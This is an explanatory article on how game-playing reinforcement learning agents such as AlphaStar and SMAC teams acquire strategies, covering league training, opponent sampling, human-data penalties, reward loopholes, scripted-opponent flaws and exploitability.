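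DeepMind describes this as an agent "chasing its tail" and illustrates it with three Protoss units. Stalkers shoot down Void Rays, which are flying warships. Void Rays beat Immortals, which can't shoot upwards, and Immortals beat Stalkers. If researchers stop training while the agent favours Void Rays, it will build them in every game. It does so only because its last opponent built Immortals, but a professional might think it had discovered something about Void Rays.

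One remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent plays against all its earlier versions in equal proportion. An agent whose opponents play rock, paper and scissors equally often gains nothing by favouring any of them. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture of all the versions converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. That guarantee covers only the mixture, so a single version within it may still play rock every time.

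DeepMind drew its agents for the December 2018 matches from the league's Nash distribution, the least exploitable mixture of the league's players. Each agent played only once, so it could rely on a strategy that a prepared opponent would beat, as long as the agent was useful as part of that mixture.

Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents, using Protoss agents on one map and a shortened training run. The ratings below use a scale on which the built-in Elite player scores 603. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any earlier version, averaged over training.

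| Opponents in training | Rating | Worst win rate against an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Earlier versions, mostly the difficult ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| The latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half the latest version, half difficult earlier ones | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play quickly produced a strong agent, but on average it lost most of its games against at least one earlier version. Playing all the old versions equally often prevented this forgetting but made the agent much weaker, probably because it wasted many games on opponents it already beat. Combining the two methods kept nearly all the benefits of both.

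### AlphaStar's league

The league behind the second version of AlphaStar had twelve agents learning at once. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. From time to time DeepMind froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. By the end of the 44 days of training, the league had almost 900 of these frozen copies.

A main agent was trained to beat all players. It spent 35% of its games in self-play and 50% against frozen players of every kind. The other 15% were against past exploiters and old main agents that it could no longer beat, or were more self-play if there were no such opponents.

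A main exploiter was trained only to beat the current main agents. Once it beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind froze a copy and reset the exploiter to an agent trained only to imitate people. The exploiter then began searching for another weakness. If the main agents were too strong for it to learn from losing to them, it trained against their older versions first.

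A league exploiter looks for a strategy that beats the whole league. Each time DeepMind froze a copy of a league exploiter, there was a one-in-four chance that it would reset the exploiter. No main exploiter trained against the league exploiter, so it could succeed with a strategy that would fail as soon as an opponent prepared for it. Vinyals and colleagues write that both main exploiters and league exploiters may find specialist strategies that "are not necessarily robust".

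In their tests, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The exploiters therefore made the main agent stronger overall, even though they weren't trained to play well overall.

Training against hostile agents may have taught AlphaStar a habit that human players also have. TLO showed a journalist from Rock Paper Shotgun a game in which AlphaStar had left a planned gap in a defensive wall of buildings and plugged it with a single unit. Vinyals attributed this to reinforcement learning and "especially" to the exploiters. Human players plug such gaps because human opponents will also run through them.

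People use some of the strategies that training produces, but some of the exploiters' attacks have no human equivalent. Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycles in the league, meaning trios of players in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in at least 70% of games. They counted about 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 that consisted entirely of main agents. The league had more exploiters than main agents, but that can't explain the difference. If a quarter of the frozen players were main agents, as among the twelve learners, and cycles were equally common among all types of player, about one cycle in 64, or some 47,000, would involve only main agents.

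Each exploiter's strategy was good against some players and bad against others, much more like rock, paper and scissors, whereas newer main agents mostly beat older ones. Only main agents played in AlphaStar's online games, which is some reassurance that the strategies seen there didn't work only against particular opponents. But the main agents had trained in a league full of exploiters, and they kept the resulting habits when they played online.

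### How a rare opponent can shape a habit

The rule for choosing frozen opponents makes such habits more likely. If the agent beats opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, it meets that opponent with probability

$$\frac{(1-x_B)^k}{\sum_C (1-x_C)^k},$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates. Vinyals and colleagues don't give the value of $k$ in the paper's main text or methods. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an independent open-source version of the league, uses a weighting called "squared" for main agents, which suggests $k=2$. With three possible opponents, the rule would work like this.

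| Agent's chance of winning | Weight if $k=2$ | Share of games if $k=2$ | Share of games if $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 57% |

The agent spends most of its time on the opponent that usually beats it, whatever the exponent. Vinyals and colleagues wanted this because exploits are strong but rare. An agent that maximised its average result over the whole league could ignore a rare exploit and still score well, but an opponent could then use that exploit to beat it every time.

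An invented example shows how the squared weighting affects the agent's style. In a league of 100 frozen players, the agent wins 90% of its games against each of 99 ordinary players and 10% against one that always opens with the same strange attack. If it met them all equally often, it would face the attack in 1% of games. With the squared weighting, the attacker has a weight of 0.81 and the other 99 have a combined weight of 0.99, so the agent faces the attack in 45% of games.

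Suppose that keeping a few extra soldiers at home would raise the agent's chance against the attacker from 10% to 60%, but lower its chance against everyone else by two percentage points. With equal sampling, this precaution would lower its average win rate by about 1.5 points, so training would discourage it. With the weighted sampling, it would raise the win rate by about 21 points. Once the agent has learned the precaution, it meets the attacker less often, in about 10% of games, but dropping the precaution would still lower its win rate by about 3 points, so it keeps the soldiers at home.

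If this agent then plays people, who use the attack in one game in a hundred or never, the precaution hurts the agent more than it helps, and experts will be right to call it wasteful. But it also makes the agent harder to exploit if someone learns the attack, so whether it is a mistake depends on who the agent will play. Self-play weakens this effect in AlphaStar, because the weighting applies to only about half to two thirds of a main agent's games.

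Building surplus workers could be a precaution of this kind, since they are most useful against opponents that raid constantly. Researchers could test this by retraining the agent in a league without raiders and counting its workers, but nobody has published such a test.

Researchers still use the weighting. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, applies it to a single agent's past versions instead of to a league. That agent plays its current self in 80% of games and old versions in the rest, so it plays difficult opponents much less often than an AlphaStar main agent did.

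### The rushes that disappeared

According to DeepMind, agents in the first AlphaStar league initially favoured quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars. Photon Cannons are towers meant for defence. In a cannon rush, a player sneaks a worker to the edge of the opponent's base and builds them there, close enough to shoot the opponent's workers and buildings. In a Dark Templar rush, a player sends these nearly invisible soldiers as early as possible, hoping the opponent can't yet detect them.

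Rushes work well early in league training. A rush needs only a few good decisions, whereas an inexperienced agent that plays a long game has thousands of chances to make a mistake. A rush also ends the game quickly, so the decisive actions make up a larger part of it and are easier to identify and reinforce. Early opponents are also bad at defending. They have learned by imitating people who know how to stop a cannon rush, but the defense takes several steps in quick succession, and an imperfect imitator is likely to get one of them wrong.

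A rush stops working once opponents learn to respond. The defender kills the worker before it finishes a cannon, or has an Observer ready to reveal the Dark Templars, and the attacker falls behind, having spent its money on a failed attack. The league's agents then moved on to other strategies, such as building extra workers and sacrificing Oracles. DeepMind compares this shift to the way human players have overturned each other's favourite strategies since the game came out.

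Human players never entirely gave up rushes. A cannon rush still wins games between people because some opponents don't scout, or panic when they do. The league's agents kept playing the opponents that had beaten them until they learned to counter them, so rushes that relied on careless opponents worked less often each week. Training against agents can therefore also remove strategies that work well against people.

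Building surplus workers leaves an agent short of soldiers early on, so the decline of the rushes may also have made this strategy safer. DeepMind lists the strategies in an order that fits this explanation, but it published no test of the connection.

### The pull of human play

Without human help, AlphaStar would hardly have learned to play at all, let alone arrived at its strategies. Vinyals and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building air units, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground units. To discover that air units are good, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of thousands of steps for building and using them, which an agent exploring at random will almost never do.

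DeepMind used human games to solve this. Every agent first learned to imitate people from 971,000 replays of players in the top 22%. It then improved by training on 16,000 games won by much stronger players, rated above 6,200.

During reinforcement learning, each agent also paid a penalty for choosing differently from the imitating agent. The penalty was based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

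$$D = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Here $P(a)$ and $Q(a)$ are the probabilities that the two policies give to action $a$. Suppose that in some position people attack 90% of the time and retreat 10%. If the agent attacks 80% of the time, the divergence is about 0.04. If it attacks only 10% of the time, the divergence is about 1.76, roughly forty times as large. (Both figures hold whichever policy we call $P$.) So the penalty for leaning away from a human habit is small, but an agent that reverses one must gain enough reward to outweigh a much larger penalty.

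The remaining method rewarded main agents for copying particular human strategies. From each replay, Vinyals and colleagues extracted a summary called $z$, made up of the first 20 units and buildings a player constructed and a record of everything that appeared later. In some training games, they gave the agent a summary from a randomly chosen human game and rewarded it for building similar things in a similar order. This made it keep practising strategies it would otherwise have dropped.

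According to DeepMind, an agent might drop a good strategy because some strategies are easier to improve than others. For example, an agent might currently win 50% of its games with ground units and 30% with air units, but be able to win 60% with air units after enough practice. Training favours the ground units, so the agent practises them more and gets better with them. It hardly practises the air units, so its win rate with them falls as its opponents improve. The agent eventually abandons air units, its best option, and its win rates make abandoning them look right.

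Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each use of human data, again with Protoss agents on one map.

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data was rated far below the game's "very easy" built-in player, which was rated 418. Starting from imitation of human play made the agent much stronger, but reinforcement learning alone then added only 84 points. Keeping its play close to human play during reinforcement learning added another 520.

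These runs were short, and a longer run without human data might have done better. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 without learning from human games, although its reward was far more detailed. So not every game of this kind requires human data, but AlphaStar depended on it.

### Were the strategies AlphaStar's own?

AlphaStar started with human openings, and DeepMind penalised it for leaving them and rewarded it for returning to them. This training and the ablations make it hard to accept literally Kelazhur's statement, in comments published by DeepMind, that AlphaStar's strategies and style were "entirely its own".

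Imitation alone doesn't explain how well AlphaStar played. The agents that had only imitated people averaged a rating of 3,699 online, while the final agents averaged about 6,050, so reinforcement learning must have changed their play a great deal. DeepMind also didn't give the final agents a human game to follow online, which left them free to choose their own openings.

AlphaStar probably took its repertoire from people and learned for itself how much of each thing to do. We should expect this from the way it trained. Building four extra workers takes only four unusual decisions in a game with thousands. The agent receives a small penalty for each, and each can help without the others. A completely new plan would require hundreds of unlikely actions before it brought any benefit. This description also fits what surprised the professionals, which was mostly familiar units in unusual numbers.

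Some of the habits that surprise professionals may have come from amateurs. Most of the replays came from players well below professional level, and amateurs do many things that professionals have learned to avoid, such as building too many workers. AlphaStar may have inherited a habit from them and kept it because it did little harm or proved useful in the league. Someone with the replays and the agents could check by comparing the number of workers per base in the human games, the imitating agent's games and the final agent's games. A habit that grew during reinforcement learning is much more likely to be the agent's own than one that was there from the start.

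The published ablations also cover only the second version of AlphaStar. The version that beat TLO and MaNa was also first trained on human replays, but DeepMind hasn't reported how it would have played without them. The best-known cases of AlphaStar surprising professionals come from that version, so we can't say exactly how much human data contributed to them.

### An agent for Generals.io

A more recent agent is a useful comparison because its game is much simpler and its training was short. For *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent to play Generals.io, a browser game on a grid. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and sends out armies to claim territory, which produces more soldiers. A player wins by capturing the enemy's general, which is hidden in fog at first. Each player can make at most one move every half-second.

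The agent first spent three hours learning to imitate people from 16,320 games, each with at least one highly rated player. It then trained for 36 hours on a single graphics processor, playing against the three most recent earlier versions of itself. When a new version won 45% of its games against them, it replaced the oldest. The threshold could be below half because the earlier versions always chose the move they rated best, while the new version still chose partly at random. Straka and Schmid describe no penalty for departing from human play after the imitation stage.

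The researchers had made the earlier agents predictable because new agents that trained against partly random opponents learned to punish the random mistakes instead of playing soundly. The training opponents clearly caused this habit, since the mistakes came from a setting that the researchers could switch off.

Self-play alone also led to a bad strategy. The agent spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced human players could fend off, yet it beat the imitating agent in 68.8% of games. Straka and Schmid then added a reward for having more land, soldiers and castles than the opponent. If $\phi(s)$ measures the agent's material advantage in state $s$, the agent receives an extra

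$$\gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

when it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. With $\gamma=1$, so that later rewards count in full, an agent that gains a castle worth 0.1 and then loses it gets 0.1 and then −0.1, so it can't profit from taking and losing castles over and over. OpenAI Five's reward lacked this protection, since a hero that gained gold and wasted it kept the points.

A reward of this form doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it did change which policy the agent learned. The new agent built up its advantage, avoided unnecessary risks, and beat the aggressive one in 71.9% of games. Both agents were trained toward what amounts to the same goal, so the aggressive strategy must have resulted, at least in part, from training getting stuck before it found a better one.

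Training against several predecessors instead of one improved the agent again, giving it a 70.2% win rate against the previous version. But its win rate against the imitating agent stayed at 73.6%. An agent can therefore get much better at beating other trained agents without getting better against an opponent that plays somewhat like a person. The extra training may still have helped against real people, because the imitating agent is a poor substitute for them.

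The final agent played 4,700 games against people and ranked among the top 25 players, but won about 10% of its games against the top five. Straka and Schmid report that when two armies approach or chase each other, the agent makes sidesteps and other evasive movements "not seen even by the top players". They base this on four replays and their own knowledge of the game, and give no count of how often top players make such movements.

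If they are right, the sidesteps are easier to interpret than AlphaStar's massed Stalkers, because both sides can make only one move every half-second, so the agent can't win by clicking faster. But it sees the whole visible grid at once and makes a new decision at every move, while people often enter several moves in advance. A person who has already queued a straight-line attack may be too slow to follow a sidestep. That would give the agent some advantage from its interface, but a much smaller one than AlphaStar had.

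The sidesteps also show why unfamiliar tactics are easier to discover in some games than in others. A sidestep takes only a few moves, and the agent learns almost immediately whether it has escaped. Random exploration can therefore produce a sidestep, but not a working fleet of air units in StarCraft.

In a few games the same agent walked its army into a dead end between mountains and couldn't get out. Straka and Schmid suspect that its network is bad at judging distances and treats some blocked paths as open, and they note that it doesn't look ahead. In another game the agent kept capturing castles while its opponent attacked it. Top players don't do these things either. The same training produced both the sidesteps and the dead ends, and we can't tell whether a move is useful or a mistake from how unusual it is.

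### More than one way to win

The strategy an agent settles on may not be the best one. In the first AlphaStar league, agents trained in the same two-week league beat TLO with what DeepMind called a wide variety of units and build orders, and MaNa said he had seen different strategies in almost every game. However, DeepMind had encouraged this variety by giving the agents different aims.

Vinyals and colleagues later used the human summaries for a similar purpose, to create a varied set of test opponents. They trained agents on 17 hand-picked strategies, including a cannon rush and early flying units. The same learning method could thus produce very different players depending on which opening the researchers fixed. They don't report how each of the 17 would have done against people, so some may have been much weaker than others.

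Later researchers have sought variety more directly, at least among the training opponents. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues gave their exploiters explicit goals and report that this made the exploiters much better at finding weaknesses.

By contrast, Liu found that each of the final AlphaStar agents used nearly the same strategy in all its online games. This shows that the strategy was good enough to win at the agent's level. The strategies it dropped may have been worse, or only slower to learn. To find out, researchers could repeat the training several times from different random starting points and see whether the agents ended up playing alike. Each run would take 44 days on hundreds of specialised processors, which may explain why DeepMind never reported doing this.

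## When does an agent win through a flaw in the simulator or in a scripted opponent?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five trained against opponents that were learning too, so a tactic that relied on one mistake tended to fail once the opponents stopped making it. Smaller research projects often use a scripted opponent instead, because it takes little compute and is always available. A script makes the same mistakes in the last training game as in the first, so training never pushes the agent to drop a tactic that relies on them. The same is true of a tactic that relies on a gap in the experiment's rules.

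### Floating buildings

In 2017, before AlphaStar, Vinyals and colleagues trained agents on full games of StarCraft II, Terran against Terran, with the easiest built-in computer player as the opponent. Some of the agents received a reward only for the result, which was 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A game counted as a tie if neither side had won after 30 minutes. After 600 million steps of training, no agent had learned to win a single game.

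The most successful of these agents found another way to avoid constant losses, which was to fly its buildings out of the attackers' range. Terran players can lift and move some of their buildings, and a player loses only when every building is destroyed. The easy computer player therefore struggled to win before time ran out.

This was a sensible response to the scoring. An agent that wins 2% of its games and loses the rest averages $0.02 - 0.98 = -0.96$ points a game, while one that always ties averages 0. An agent that wins with probability $p$ and otherwise loses averages $2p - 1$, so fighting is better than a certain tie only if it wins more than half its games. If a weak agent improved from 2% to 10%, its average would rise to just −0.8. An agent that had already learned to tie would have to accept lower scores through a long period of practice before fighting gave it a higher average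 than tying.

A different score for ties would change this. If a tie is worth $d$ points, fighting is better when

$$p > \frac{1+d}{2}.$$

With $d = -0.5$, an agent needs to win only a quarter of its games for fighting to be worthwhile, and with $d = -1$ any chance of winning is enough.

Lifting buildings is legal, and human Terran players sometimes do it when they are losing. But the agent benefited from a time limit the researchers had added and from an opponent that was bad at hunting down floating buildings. A competent opponent would send flying units after them.

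Vinyals and colleagues trained other agents on the game's running score, and most of them left their first workers mining and built nothing else. The score counts unspent resources, living units and finished buildings, so buying a worker doesn't change it immediately, while disturbing the miners slows its growth. More workers would have mined more minerals and eventually earned a higher score, so the agents had got stuck on what was at best a poor exploit.

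### Small battles with an enemy that follows one order

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much smaller test of 14 battles with no economy. Each soldier on the learning side is controlled by a separate agent, which sees only what is near that soldier and can't send messages to the other agents. The team earns reward for damaging enemies, killing them and winning. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat, so the agents gain nothing by hiding.

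Some battles are hard even against a scripted enemy, because the enemy often has more or better soldiers. Samvelyan and colleagues tried a simple rule: the whole team attacks the nearest enemy soldier until it dies, then moves on to the next. The rule performed fairly poorly across the 14 battles.

SMAC sets the computer player to "very difficult", but this setting may do nothing. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) became suspicious while building *SMAClite*, a free imitation of SMAC that runs without StarCraft II, because the enemy's behaviour looked too simple to them. On three maps, they had agents act at random and changed the difficulty while keeping the random seed fixed. The rewards stayed identical to at least ten decimal places. When they removed the computer player, the enemy soldiers still behaved in exactly the same way.

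Michalski and colleagues concluded that the enemy army follows a single order in the map file to march to a certain point, usually where the agents start, and attack anything on the way. The game's automatic rules select each soldier's targets and steer it around obstacles, but nobody commands the army, so it doesn't retreat, regroup or save its best soldiers. Samvelyan and colleagues had written that the difficulty setting affects how the enemy fights, but removing the computer player is a more direct test, at least for those three maps.

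### Which tactics need the enemy to be naive?

Kiting is probably the best-known tactic in SMAC. On one map, three Stalkers face five Zealots, which beat them at close range. The Stalkers shoot, run while the Zealots chase them, then turn and shoot again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Stalker moves 4 metres a second, a Zealot moves 3, and the Stalker has to stand still for half a second to shoot. The Zealot gains 1.5 metres during the shot, and the Stalker needs 1.5 seconds of running to restore the distance. The Stalker can therefore fire once every two seconds and never be hit, as long as it has room to run.

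A thinking opponent could make kiting harder by spreading the Zealots out to trap the Stalkers in a corner, but couldn't make the Zealots faster or give them a ranged attack. If the Zealots retreated, the Stalkers could follow and keep shooting. Kiting depends mostly on range and speed, so it should still work to some extent against such an opponent, and human players use it against each other for the same reason.

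Baiting can also still work against some different opponents. On another map, two Stalkers attack a Spine Crawler, a Zerg building that strikes nearby enemies. Michalski and colleagues saw one Stalker draw the building's attacks, fight until the Stalker was nearly dead, and then back away, so that the building attacked the other Stalker. The trick didn't always win the battle, but a human player controlling the Spine Crawler couldn't hit a Stalker that had moved out of range either.

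A third team, with three Stalkers and five Zealots against an identical army, seems to have relied more on the enemy's automatic targeting. Its Zealots moved to where the enemy Stalkers would shoot at them first, which protected the team's own Stalkers because Zealots can take more hits. A human opponent could notice this and order the enemy Stalkers to target the team's Stalkers instead, but the automatic rule can't make that change.

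These are all interpretations of watched games, as Michalski and colleagues acknowledge about their own descriptions. The agents' interface may also have contributed. At the speed people normally play, each SMAC agent chooses an action about every 0.36 seconds, or 168 times a minute. Together, three Stalkers make about 500 decisions a minute, and the 27 Marines on SMAC's largest Marine map make about 4,500. Many of those decisions just continue the last order, but no human player could give 27 soldiers separate instructions at that rate, so even a tactic that works against a good commander may be useless to a person.

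### Letting the enemy heal

In one SMAClite battle, the agents earned an average return of 24.63, although Michalski and colleagues had scaled the reward so that a perfect battle should earn about 20. Both armies included a Medivac, a flying unit that heals soldiers. The agents killed the enemy Medivac last, even though every soldier it healed had to be shot again. They also stopped shooting at some wounded enemies until the Medivac had healed them.

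SMAClite rewards agents for every point of damage, including damage to health that an enemy Medivac has restored. Suppose an enemy loses 50 health, gets it back and loses it again. Before scaling, the agents receive the reward for 100 points of damage, though the enemy's health is only 50 points lower than at the start. A team that is sure of winning can repeat this cycle until time runs out.

The loophole came from an attempt to improve on SMAC. According to Michalski and colleagues, the original subtracts each enemy's new health from its old health, so the agents receive a negative reward when an enemy heals. In the same example, they earn $50 - 50 + 50 = 50$ and gain nothing extra from the healing. Michalski and colleagues removed the penalty because they thought it was wrong to penalise agents for something the enemy did. But the penalty had also prevented the agents from earning the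 same reward twice, much as the material-advantage reward did in the Generals.io agent.

Here the agents were exploiting the reward, not a particularly weak opponent, since a Medivac is supposed to heal its side. The win rate would not have shown this, because a team that delays its victory to collect more reward still wins.

### Moving the same agents to the real game

Michalski and colleagues then tested their trained agents in the original SMAC without further training. The enemy army follows the same kind of order in both simulators, so the comparison mainly tests how well the tactics work in a different simulator. The table gives average returns, and its first column shows the same agents' returns in SMAC at the start of their training.

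| Battle | Start of training, in SMAC | After training, in SMAC | After training, in SMAClite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers against a Spine Crawler | 0 | 11.4 | 16.22 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 3.09 | 8.96 | 20 |
| Two armies with Medivacs | 1.87 | 6.70 | 24.63 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 3.35 | 4.48 | 20.25 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 3.13 | 9.33 | 18.1 |
| Zerglings and exploding Banelings on each side | 18.97 | 19.84 | 19.14 |

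Training in SMAClite helped on every map, which Michalski and colleagues reasonably take as evidence that the two simulators require similar skills. But the agents also lost about half their return or more on four of the six maps when they switched simulators. The battle with Medivacs exaggerates the loss, because the two simulators count healing differently.

The six Zealots are the clearest case of a tactic that relied on the simulator. They defend a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings, and in SMAClite they learned to stand in a line so that the Zerglings crowded together in front. Blocking the passage is a sound idea, and Samvelyan and colleagues designed the map to require it. The agents' line worked in SMAClite but was almost useless against real StarCraft II Zerglings, which were much better at getting around it. SMAClite moves its units with a general method for avoiding collisions,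 which is worse at surrounding an enemy.

Kiting also lost about half its return, although the tactic doesn't depend on a particular simulator. Attacks in SMAClite are instant, while in StarCraft II a soldier needs time to strike and its target can sometimes step away. Michalski and colleagues expected this to make kiting easier in StarCraft II. The agents had probably learned to time their kiting for SMAClite, so the tactic failed in part because of how they carried it out.

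### Policies that hardly look at the enemy

An agent may not be reacting to its opponent at all. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested this by training open-loop policies, which here chose actions without observing the position or health of any soldier. Each agent knew only which soldier it controlled and how much time had passed. They compared these policies with ordinary ones, using two popular training methods, MAPPO and QMIX.

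On four maps, including the one with three Stalkers and five Zealots on each side, the open-loop MAPPO policies, which couldn't observe the battle, did as well as the ones that could. On two maps with larger groups of Marines, the open-loop policies did clearly worse but still won often. There were only four maps where neither method could train a good open-loop policy. The passage with the Zerglings was one of them, so holding it requires agents to respond to what happens.

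The open-loop policies still received SMAC's list of the actions currently available to each agent. Attacking an enemy is on that list only when the enemy is within range, so the policies could detect when an enemy had come close. That is far less information than a player would normally need, and it doesn't show which enemy is nearly dead.

Memorised actions work because the battles barely change. The same units start in the same places, and the enemy units start with the same command. StarCraft II itself has only a little randomness, mostly in weapon speed and the order in which it updates units. A team that wins once by attacking the left-hand Stalker at second three and stepping back at second five will probably win again by doing the same.

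In a clip of such a team, a well-timed retreat may look like a reaction to an injury even though the soldier would have retreated at that moment anyway. To tell the difference, a researcher could injure the soldier two seconds earlier and see whether it retreats earlier too.

Ellis and colleagues found the same regularity in ordinary QMIX policies, which estimate how much reward the team can still expect. The policies had detailed observations of the battle, but a second network trained to predict their estimates from the time alone had an error of only 5–10% of the average estimate for most of each battle on these maps.

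### Random armies and positions

SMACv2, Ellis and colleagues' replacement, changes the battle every time by drawing each soldier at random from three types and placing the armies in random positions. Sometimes the two sides face each other, and sometimes the enemy surrounds the agents. A team of five can have $3^5 = 243$ combinations of soldiers, counting which agent gets which type, before the positions vary. A fixed list of actions that suits one battle will usually be wrong for the next.

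The open-loop policy failed to learn on any SMACv2 map. Ordinary policies had won nearly every battle on most of the old maps, but on the new ones Ellis and colleagues report "roughly even win rates" when the armies were equal, and very low ones when the enemy had extra soldiers. The new battles are also harder to learn, so the lower win rates don't mean that the old policies knew nothing. The open-loop policy's failure is better evidence, because it shows directly that memorising no longer works.

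SMACv2 keeps the enemy's behaviour unchanged. If enemy Stalkers always shoot the closest unit, agents can learn to keep a Zealot closest to them wherever the battle starts. This would count as generalisation in SMACv2 because it works in battles the agents have never seen, but it would fail against an opponent that chose its targets differently.

### Changing the enemy's script

Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *SMAC-Hard*, which lets researchers script several enemy strategies and switch between them at random. Researchers can also withhold some strategies until the test, or have another learning agent control the enemy. According to *MARPO* (2025), which used both SMAC and SMAC-Hard, the original SMAC's opponents vary so little that agents often overfit, adapting too closely to the opponents they trained against.

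A team's win rate may fall against a new script because the new script is stronger, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the team's tactics relied on the old one. Suppose a team wins 95% of its battles against the old script and 30% against a new one. If a second team trained on the new script from the start also wins only 35%, most of the drop comes from the stronger enemy. If the second team wins 90%, the first has a weakness that training could have removed, and its original tactics probably relied on the old script.

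Researchers should also report the result for each script separately. A team that has learned to beat one particular script might win 95% of its battles against it and 20% against each of two others, which averages 45% when all three are equally common. A team that wins 45% of its battles against each script has the same average.

Later tests vary the enemy in different ways. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mixed opponents on three maps, including the kiting map. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the battle the same and adjusts several parts of the enemy's behaviour separately, which makes a failure easier to explain. If the agents fail only when the enemy picks its targets differently, they were probably relying on how it used to pick them.

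Scripted opponents do only what somebody thought to write. *SLICR* (2026) extends SMAC-Hard with opponents that are frozen copies of trained enemy teams, as in DeepMind's AlphaStar league. *Starcraft+* describes an arena where teams trained by different methods fight each other. Trained opponents can discover a weakness that no scriptwriter had noticed, but they also have weaknesses of their own, which a team can learn to exploit.

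### A choice between fighting and running

In *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026), five Marines can win either by killing a group of three, five or eight enemy Marines or by reaching an unguarded beacon. A cliff divides the map, and the Marines can cross it only by two bridges. The starting positions vary, the whole map is visible, and each game lasts at most five minutes. The enemies stand still until provoked.

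In preliminary experiments, Panda and colleagues trained agents from scratch with three standard methods, for 10 million steps each. The agents had no human games to copy and no series of easier lessons, but they learned to move around the map coherently and engage the enemy.

The final reward is 25 points for reaching the beacon and 10 for killing the enemies. Losing the fight costs 10 points, and running out of time costs 15. Suppose that an agent reaches the beacon with probability $q$ and otherwise runs out of time. Leaving aside the rewards for progress along the way, it averages

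$$25q - 15(1-q) = 40q - 15.$$

An agent that wins every fight gets 10 points, so running for the beacon is better once $q$ exceeds 62.5%. An agent that wins only half its fights averages 0 points, so running is better once $q$ exceeds 37.5%. Agents that avoided fights they could win were only choosing the larger reward, which researchers might mistake for caution.

The beacon is also safer to approach than it would be in a real StarCraft II match, where a human opponent would put at least one Marine beside it or block a bridge. Walking past motionless enemies to an unguarded target is a good strategy for this map, but it doesn't show that the agent would know when to avoid a fight in a real match.

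The penalty for running out of time prevents the sort of stalling that the Terran agent learned, but it may be too large. An agent that can't win the fight or reach the beacon loses 15 points by waiting and only 10 by attacking and dying, so it scores better by starting a fight it will lose. Panda and colleagues record beacon, victory, defeat and time-out as separate outcomes, which would make such a habit easier to notice than a single win rate would.

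### Why researchers still use fixed opponents

Samvelyan and colleagues designed SMAC to study how agents cooperate when each sees only part of a battle, not to discover good StarCraft strategies. They say it isn't meant for training agents to play the full game. Before SMAC, researchers often invented a small problem for each paper, so it was hard to tell whether a new method was better or just had an easier problem. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore asked everyone to leave the maps, difficulty and time limits unchanged.

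A fixed opponent is useful for comparing methods. If one method wins 80% of its battles and another wins 50% against the same enemy, the difference can't come from one of them having faced a stronger enemy, as it could if the opponents were learning. Vinyals and colleagues defended the built-in computer player on similar grounds, saying that it is fast and gives everyone a consistent opponent.

The ranking of training methods may also carry over between simulators even when the learned tactics don't. Michalski and colleagues trained nine methods in SMAClite and found largely the same ranking as in SMAC, although most of the agents they moved from one simulator to the other did much worse. A method can learn quickly in both simulators but produce different tactics in each.

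The argument is weaker on maps where memorised actions are enough. A method can rank first there by finding one sequence of actions that works, which is a different skill from coordinating soldiers in a changing battle. The near-perfect scores that Ellis and colleagues mention are another problem, because two methods look the same when both win almost every time. Ellis and colleagues recommend using several benchmarks, and some researchers do. For instance, in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared their method with nine others on SMAC, SMACv2 and a simpler game about gathering food.

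## What happens when an agent meets opponents unlike those it trained against?

Agents that learned by playing other agents have lost to people who used unfamiliar strategies, though some agents were much easier to beat this way than others. Visitors to a tournament in 2017 found three ways to beat OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot. When thousands of teams played OpenAI Five over a long weekend in 2019, it lost only 42 of 7,257 games.

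### What exploitability measures

The exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\sigma} u(\sigma, \pi) - v,$$

where $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average score of a counter-strategy $\sigma$ against $\pi$, and $v$ is the score that perfect play by both sides would give. In a symmetrical game, $v$ is zero. The rock-paper-scissors player from earlier who favoured rock has an exploitability of 0.25, the average gain from always playing paper.

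Nobody can compute this maximum for StarCraft or Dota 2, since it covers every possible strategy. But any opponent that wins more than half its games gives a lower bound on it. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an opponent that wins a fraction $w$ of its games averages $2w - 1$ per game, so a team that reliably wins 70% shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.4. A thousand failed attempts to beat the agent are weaker evidence that its exploitability is low, because another team may find a better strategy.

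Training a new agent against a frozen one is a more systematic way to search for the frozen agent's weaknesses. AlphaStar's main exploiters did roughly this during league training, except that their opponents kept improving.

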